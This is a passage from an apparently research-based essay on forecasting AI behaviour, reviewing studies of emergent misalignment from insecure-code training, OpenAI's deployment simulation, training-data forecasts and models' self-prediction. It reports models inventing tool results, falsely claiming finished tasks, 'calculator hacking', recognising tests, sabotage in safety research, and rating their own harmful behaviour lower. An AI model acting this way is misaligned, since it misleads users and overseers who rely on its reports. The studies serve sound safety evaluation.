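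Seeing a chart reduced the error in the second session. The effect on ratings made before the chat was about half a standard deviation (d = −0.49), but participants made these ratings while looking at a chart of the scores they were trying to predict. Karny and colleagues regard this part mainly as a check that people understood the display. For ratings made after the chat, the effect was smaller (d = −0.36), and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one (d = −0.32). They argue that participants could not simply copy these answers, because they had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation. That is reasonable, but someone who roughly averaged the changing chart in their head would also have done well. The result shows that people can use a display of the model's scores, but it doesn't show that they learned to predict a chatbot without one.

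Participants who never saw a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by a barely significant 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while the groups that saw one showed no significant rise. This suggests that experience without measured results may increase confidence more than accuracy, but the evidence is modest because these results do not establish that the groups differed.

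Two participants illustrate the problem of treating activations as the outcome. One asked the role-playing character for advice on making friends, called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. Its empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38, so the study counted her rating as a large error, although the replies did read as supportive. Another participant found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" even though the fixed chart showed mild empathy. Its empathy score had fallen sharply when he started asking about his finances, and he noticed this drop from the text alone because the fixed chart could not show it.

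Activation scores could be a useful warning, because a model might be inclined to flatter a user before any flattery appears in its replies. But a company that wants to know whether its coding agent mentions a missing file needs to predict the message the user receives, so an engineer who predicts that message correctly has made a good forecast even if they misjudge the activations.

### A training result that few people expected

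Training can change a model much more than prompting can, and it may change behaviour that the developers didn't intend to change. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They expected the model to learn only this narrow habit. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

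The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a later paper on its causes. They had chosen the training examples themselves and could read all of them, but they still did not know how the model would generalize. The effect also depended on details that a forecaster could easily have thought unimportant. When the researchers kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for a computer security class, they did not find similar misalignment.

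Before publishing the result in 2025, the team asked other researchers who did not know about it to rate how surprising each of a list of possible results would be. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that people had not expected the result. He called this a "little survey" and gave no sample size, rating scale or average rating, so it is unclear whether nearly everyone was surprised or only a majority.

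The survey's main strength is that respondents had to commit to predictions before seeing the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the discovery, describes people on Twitter who said afterwards that the result was obvious, and it quotes Evans citing the survey in reply to one of them. The referees for *Nature*, who did not have to predict the result before seeing it, disagreed about whether it was surprising. In the published *Peer Review File*, one found the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another thought it unsurprising, because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training might remove refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that a model that stops refusing harmful requests differs from one that gives malicious answers to harmless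 questions, and that the two kinds of model had behaved differently in their tests.

But the respondents had not built or trained the model, and they did not state probabilities. "Very surprising" could mean a 1% chance to one researcher and a 15% chance to another, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from such ratings. The result had also already surprised the team, which gave them a reason to ask about it. If perfectly calibrated researchers give each of 100 results a 5% chance, about five will occur, and someone who hears only about those five could wrongly conclude that the researchers are poor forecasters. One surprising result shows that experts can miss something important, but it doesn't show how often they do.

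The same caution applies to the one account of an AI company's staff. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could test the models' capabilities. These models turned out to be somewhat misaligned in ways that went beyond helping with harmful requests. Evans said that Anthropic had not intended this and that the people using the models in their work had not realized it. These people were insiders, but Evans did not report that anyone had asked them for a forecast beforehand. They may have judged such misalignment unlikely or never thought about it. Their hopes could have influenced them in either case, but we can't tell from this account whether they did.

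### Picking the better research idea

A fairer test of researchers uses many questions that weren't chosen for their surprising answers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. They recruited 25 language model researchers, five for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their topic. The researchers read summaries of each pair without the results and picked the idea they thought had done better on most of at least three benchmarks, spending an average of nine minutes per pair.

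A majority of the five researchers picked the right idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected by chance. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the researchers may have had some skill, but probably not much, on these questions, which Wen and colleagues describe as challenging.

When Wen and colleagues counted only the best researcher on each topic, accuracy rose to 60.0%. They intended this as a ceiling for human performance, but it isn't evidence of expertise, because they picked the best researcher using the same answers they then scored, and luck inflates the figure. If five people independently tossed coins for nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The best score would be somewhat lower if people's guesses tended to agree, but these researchers did not agree much. An individual's answer matched the group's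 majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for coin tosses.

A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. They had started with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, and given it a tool for finding related papers. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, even with the same tool. The pairs evidently contained useful clues, which the model learned to use from the 6,000 examples. Few researchers ever get feedback on nearly that many of their own predictions.

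The researchers had no obvious stake in these results. None of them was judging a method they had built, and Wen and colleagues excluded three answers because the person answering had already read about both ideas. Some of their errors seem to have come from treating mathematical complexity as a sign of a better idea, since they often picked the more complex idea in pairs where it had lost. Removing people with a stake from a panel therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

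The test did not measure how well the researchers judged their own uncertainty, because they gave no probabilities. Someone 51% sure of each answer would have received the same score as someone 99% sure of the same answers. The format may also have encouraged hunches, as asking people to pick a winner did in the experiments with marked cards.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who predicted the results of six new experiments got only about 40% of their answers fully right, even though one of them had run the experiments.

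### What insiders know and what they want

Insiders have extra information, but some of it is less useful than it seems. Someone who writes a system prompt knows what she meant by it, but the model receives only her words. If she intended "be supportive" to include honest criticism and didn't write that down, knowing her intention could make her forecast worse than a stranger's. People who train a model know what examples they used, which is information about the model itself. Betley and colleagues had this information and still expected the wrong result.

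Measured results from an earlier version probably help forecasters more. An engineer who knows that the last version of her agent didn't mention the missing file in 20% of runs has a sensible starting point for forecasting the next one. The model that Wen and colleagues trained also improved by learning from past results, though it is only an analogy for a human engineer. None of the experiments gave an earlier version's results to some forecasters and withheld them from others, so they can't show how much the results help.

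A biased insider can still be more accurate than an unbiased outsider. In other fields, Google's internal markets were too optimistic about the company and nevertheless forecast better than its own experts. If a forecaster's errors have an average of b and a standard deviation of σ, her mean squared error is

b² + σ².

Suppose an engineer's forecasts of the omission rate are 5 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Her mean squared error is 25 + 64 = 89. An outsider with no bias and a standard deviation of 15 points has a mean squared error of 225. The outsider's mean squared error would be lower than the engineer's only if her bias exceeded about 12.7 points.

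The comparison changes when a company averages many forecasts. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that everyone shares. If the random errors are independent, the average of ten such engineers' forecasts has a mean squared error of 25 + 64/10 = 31.4, and the average of ten such outsiders' forecasts has one of 225/10 = 22.5. The outsiders' average is therefore more accurate, even though a single engineer is more accurate than a single outsider. But outsiders can share a bias too, for example if they have all read the same specification and assume that the agent follows it. If they all underestimate omissions by 4 points, the mean squared error of their average rises to 38.5, which is higher than the engineers' 31.4.

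These numbers are invented, and no study described here supplies the real ones. *Neural Transparency* tested people on prompts they had written, and the follow-up tested people on prompts they had not written, but the results can't be compared directly because the two studies used different models, traits and measures of error. Wen and colleagues compared researchers with a trained model, not with the inventors of the ideas. The survey on emergent misalignment recorded outsiders' views, but the team that did the training left no scored forecast. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether insiders predict AI systems better or worse than outsiders do.

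Researchers could begin to find out by making the comparison suggested earlier, between people's forecasts for their own prompts and for other people's. Karny and colleagues saved all the prompts and their scores, so researchers would only need to show each of the 80 prompts to a stranger and ask for the same eight ratings. This would largely avoid the problem of matching scales. If the author of a prompt predicted 0.7 for honesty, a stranger predicted 0.5 and the score was 0.3, their errors would be 0.4 and 0.2. A small shift in the score's zero point would change both errors but not the difference of 0.2 between them. With 80 pairs, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.31 standard deviations.

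Asking both groups how much they wanted each trait would help separate the authors' hopes from their knowledge of what they had meant. To find out which group was more accurate, the researchers would also need people to label the chatbots' replies, because comparing the groups' predictions with each other can't show which are closer to what the chatbots do.

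## Forecasting by simulated release and by AI models

A developer can also forecast a new model's behaviour without asking anyone for an estimate, by giving it the requests that users have been sending to the old model and counting how often each behaviour occurs. OpenAI announced a method of this kind, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gave the details and results in July. The forecasts come from a fixed procedure, but OpenAI staff designed it and ran it on their own company's models, and nobody recorded what they hoped to find.

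### Replaying conversations with a new model

The procedure has five steps.

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Staff fix the list of behaviours and the grader's instructions. The grader, itself a language model, counts how many replies show each behaviour, and these rates are the forecast.
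5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

If 28 of 100,000 regenerated replies invent a tool's output, for example, the forecast is 28 per 100,000.

Conventional safety tests can't produce such a forecast directly, because testers deliberately choose difficult prompts. Models can also recognize these tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

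The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so a conversation in which a user uploaded three of four sales files would not have been in the sample. The procedure regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded.

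### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception. The team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts below are the April ones, given as rates per 100,000 replies.

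| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
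| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low.

The team had predicted that the simulation would beat a simple rival, the assumption that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2. It scored both with the penalty

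−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

where p is the forecast rate and K of the N sampled replies show the behaviour. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it suits rare events better. The Brier score would charge only about one ten-millionth for the miss on calculator hacking.

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was no lower (p = 0.66). Its largest gain, on tool results, roughly cancelled its largest loss, on statements that the model treated as untrue in its reasoning. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

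Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. This is some evidence that the simulation can detect change. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage.

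A developer may only want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, when a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's older tests only on disallowed content. The older tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, got the direction right in seven of 13 cases (54%), and the simulation did so in 12 (92%).

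This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where the tests had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the older tests in seven. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

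The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

The largest errors seem fixable. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the difference came from the simulated environment rather than the choice of conversations. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, and has since corrected this. If the simulated environment had matched the real one exactly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

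### Where preferences can still enter

An engineer who hopes for few false claims about tools can influence what the grader counts, even though she can't change a count of 198. People chose the 20 behaviours, and added calculator hacking only after GPT-5.1 had started doing it in public. The automated audit, run afterwards on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, would have found it in time. People also wrote the grader's instructions, which include judgements such as when a request for confirmation is "needless".

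A forecast can match the outcome even if those instructions are flawed. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate, but both numbers will be half their true values. OpenAI's graders also read the model's private reasoning, and may miss deception that doesn't show up there.

Setting the release threshold is also a normative judgement. Even with a forecast that false claims about tools will triple, the company has to decide whether 200 in 100,000 is too many.

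Staff also make choices during the analysis. The April update improved the comparison with the no-change forecast, from p = 0.64 to p = 0.20. The team later found it had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 268, an error that favoured its own method, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.66. Another correction weakened the simulation's lead over the older tests in estimating rates, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the team no longer describes that result as confirmatory. Because the forecasts and rules were registered, the team could correct these two favourable results without quietly changing anything else, and readers could see the effect.

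### Coding agents, outsiders and rare events

A chat reply is fairly easy to regenerate, but a coding agent's session is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

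To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected by chance. Realism matters in the missing sales file example because a simulator that invents the third file removes the obstacle, so the forecast will contain no omissions. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 on coding work but no outcomes to check them against.

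Outsiders have less of a stake but don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and in 64% of cases the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better. An outside auditor could therefore roughly check a developer's forecasts, at least for chat.

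Neither group will learn much about very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

### Forecasting from the training data

Deployment simulation needs a finished model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tried to predict misbehaviour before training, when a developer could still change the data. Its benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, contains over 5,000 questions, built from 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure. A typical question asks whether training a given model on a given set of 1,000 examples will make it noticeably more sycophantic. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, with one misaligned option per question. The answer was "yes" if the model chose the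 misaligned option significantly more often than before training, and the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

All the forecasters were language models or statistical formulas. Chen and colleagues tested them on 426 questions about the five most capable target models and on datasets held back from the rest of the work. About 22% of the answers were "yes".

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question whose answer turned out to be "yes" than to a randomly chosen one whose answer was "no", with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The measure ignores calibration, so a forecaster who gives every "yes" question a probability of 2% and every "no" question 1% also scores 1.

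Leading models did badly when simply asked for a probability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, though they had seen 100 of the training examples and a description of the target model. Far better, at 0.80, was a "decomposed" forecaster that combines four signals:

- the base rate α, or how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs on other models and data;
- the coherence γ, or how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure, as scored by a language model after another has searched the data and written a report;
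- the breadth B, which is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failures;
- the susceptibility b, or how often the target model picks the misaligned option before training.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability p:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b,

with weights fitted to weaker models whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Of the two readings of the dataset, the formula relies almost entirely on breadth. This fits what Betley and colleagues found with insecure code, where narrow training caused misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. A forecaster who asks only whether the data are about deception will miss much of the deception they cause.

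The fitted weights matter as well as the signals. Given the same four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol could tell which training runs were riskier nearly as well as the formula, with an AUROC of 0.785, but it was worse at estimating how risky they were. Its Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula (lower is better). Because 22% of the answers were "yes", forecasting 22% for every question would have scored about 0.17.

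These scores don't show whether the prompted models were too hopeful, because neither AUROC nor the Brier score gives the direction of an error. The outcomes are also multiple-choice answers. When Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the trained models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but in long simulated conversations the benefit was within the margin of error.

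### Asking a model about itself

Chen and colleagues also had the target models forecast the effects of their own training. These forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low score may reflect poor forecasting skill in general rather than poor self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a better test of self-knowledge. They measured nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict each rate. The correlations below show how well different predictions identified the situations that produced more of the behaviour.

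| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own answer, given its past results | 0.19 |
| The model's own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
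| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions improved the forecasts, but models predicted their own behavior no better than other models did. On this evidence, a developer who can't test a new model would predict its behavior better by measuring similar models than by asking the new one. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

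Asking models about "you" did change the level of their answers. For harmful behaviours, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and about nine points lower when they could see the exact questions. On tests of ability, where a high score is good, they gave themselves higher rates. This pattern may reflect desirability bias or misreporting, as it would suggest in a person, or it may come from training on text in which AI assistants describe themselves as safe and capable. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating.

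They also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict themselves on narrow questions, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. An engineer's warning can similarly turn out wrong because it leads her team to fix the fault, though here the outcome changed because of the training, not the prediction.

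*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models' self-reported altruism with their choices. The models rated their agreement with statements about altruism, then made 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% on a scale from 0 to 100%, and they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

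The 12-point gap compares two different scales, so it is weak evidence that the models' self-ratings are inflated. The apparent optimism of people predicting their own chatbots has the same weakness. Harder dilemmas would have widened the gap without any change in the models. In a pilot study that offered a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. The correlation between self-rating and choice was 0.36, and with only 24 models the true figure could be anything from zero to quite strong.

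### Whether models confuse "should" with "will"

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six language models about someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would report it. A panel might ask an engineer nearly the same questions.

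The models answered that reporting was right in over 90% of cases, but that people would report in only about half, and less often when the culprit was close to them. In one case, where a best friend had committed a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it, because of loyalty. When asked "Do you report it?", the models again answered "yes" in over 90% of cases, which matched their answers about what was right rather than their predictions of what people would do.

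The experiment shows only that a model asked what it would do is likely to give its normative judgement, which may or may not be a good forecast. It does not show that models mistake what they ought to do for what they will do. No model actually had a crime to report, so the third answer is a stated intention with no behaviour to compare it with. A model that said it would report in 90% of cases may have been right.

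Training may strengthen this tendency. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models. One model in each pair had only learned to predict text, and the other was a version of it further trained to give responses people approve of. Both predicted 10,050 choices that people had made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion and cooperation. The model without the further training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, and telling the models to predict what a human would do made no difference. In single-round games, however, the further-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons.

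Shapira and colleagues explain both results by a "normative bias". They argue that people in long games bluff and retaliate, which human raters wouldn't endorse, while people in short games stay closer to textbook strategies. This is plausible, but they use "normative" both for what raters approve of and for what game theory prescribes. For short games, their evidence is that the further-trained models' predictions lie closer to the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying the other player, which raters are unlikely to approve of. The result shows that the extra training makes models worse at predicting people in long interactions, but not that they go wrong by predicting good behaviour.

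*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models predicted what people do better than what people think one should do. For close relationships, their F1 score was 0.69 for behaviour and 0.62 for norms. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. So these models had no general habit of answering with a norm.

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind. For hours of television a day, the answers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25. This first number fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories. That result is weaker than it looks, because the first number averaged between 2 and 4 in 25 of the 36 categories, including 3.7 for calories in a day. When the average is large and the ideal is zero, as with students cheating in exams, any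 small number counts as closer to the ideal.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. They invented a hobby, "glubbing", listed the weekly hours 100 people spent on it, and told GPT-4 that either more or fewer hours were healthier. GPT-4 still estimated the average accurately, but the numbers it gave spontaneously moved significantly towards what the prompt had called healthy. Similarly, in experiments with marked cards, people's wishes affect their hunches much more than the probabilities they state.

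All of this evidence concerns predictions of human behaviour or of the model's own behaviour. No experiment here asked language models both what another AI system should do and what it will do, then scored the prediction. Until one does, the safest inference is that someone using a model as a forecaster should ask it for a rate, and ask about "an AI agent" rather than "you".

### Old evidence and new conditions

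Every method in this section uses past behaviour to predict future behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how accurate such predictions can be in principle. Its assumptions favour the observer, who has unlimited data and is predicting an AI system that always picks the action it expects to work best and knows exactly what each action does under familiar conditions.

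In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Two types have blood pressure at level 1 and three at level 0. Treatment A works for both types at level 1, and B works for one of them. At level 0, each treatment works for one of the three types. Now all the patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will the system choose?

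The system may have learned a model of the world in which A would now work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, or one in which A would work for 40% and B for 80%. Both models fit everything the system has done, because nobody has seen how the three level-0 types respond at level 1.

An observer can rule out B only if A does better even on the worst assumption about A and the best assumption about B. At worst, A works for none of the three unseen types and so for 40% of patients. At best, B works for all three and so for 80%. In general, for an outcome that is either good or bad, and with no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out B only if

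P(level 1 and good outcome under A) + P(level 1 and bad outcome under B) > 1.

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither term can exceed the share of patients who were already at level 1. The observer therefore can't be certain of anything about the system's choice unless the new condition already covered more than half of the old cases. If it covered 90% of them, and A worked for 80% of all patients and B for 30%, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the observer could be sure the system wouldn't choose B.

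Bellot and colleagues also prove that no record of a system's behaviour can rule out any choice if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how. Prediction also becomes harder when less is assumed about the system. If its goal has no known connection to the one the observer measures, the record again can't rule out any choice.

These limits reduce certainty, but a forecaster can still think one choice far more likely than another. Most new releases also resemble the last one closely enough for old conversations to be informative. Williams and colleagues warn, though, that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

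Suppose the engineer has only watched her coding agent work for users who check its totals, and the company now wants to run it overnight with nobody checking. The agent may have mentioned missing files because users need to know, or because users would have noticed. The logs fit both explanations, so she can't use them to tell which is right. Bellot and colleagues show that observing a system in experiments that set some of the conditions narrows the range of possible behaviour. She could test the two explanations directly by running the agent unattended a few hundred times with a file deleted, provided it doesn't recognize the runs as a test.
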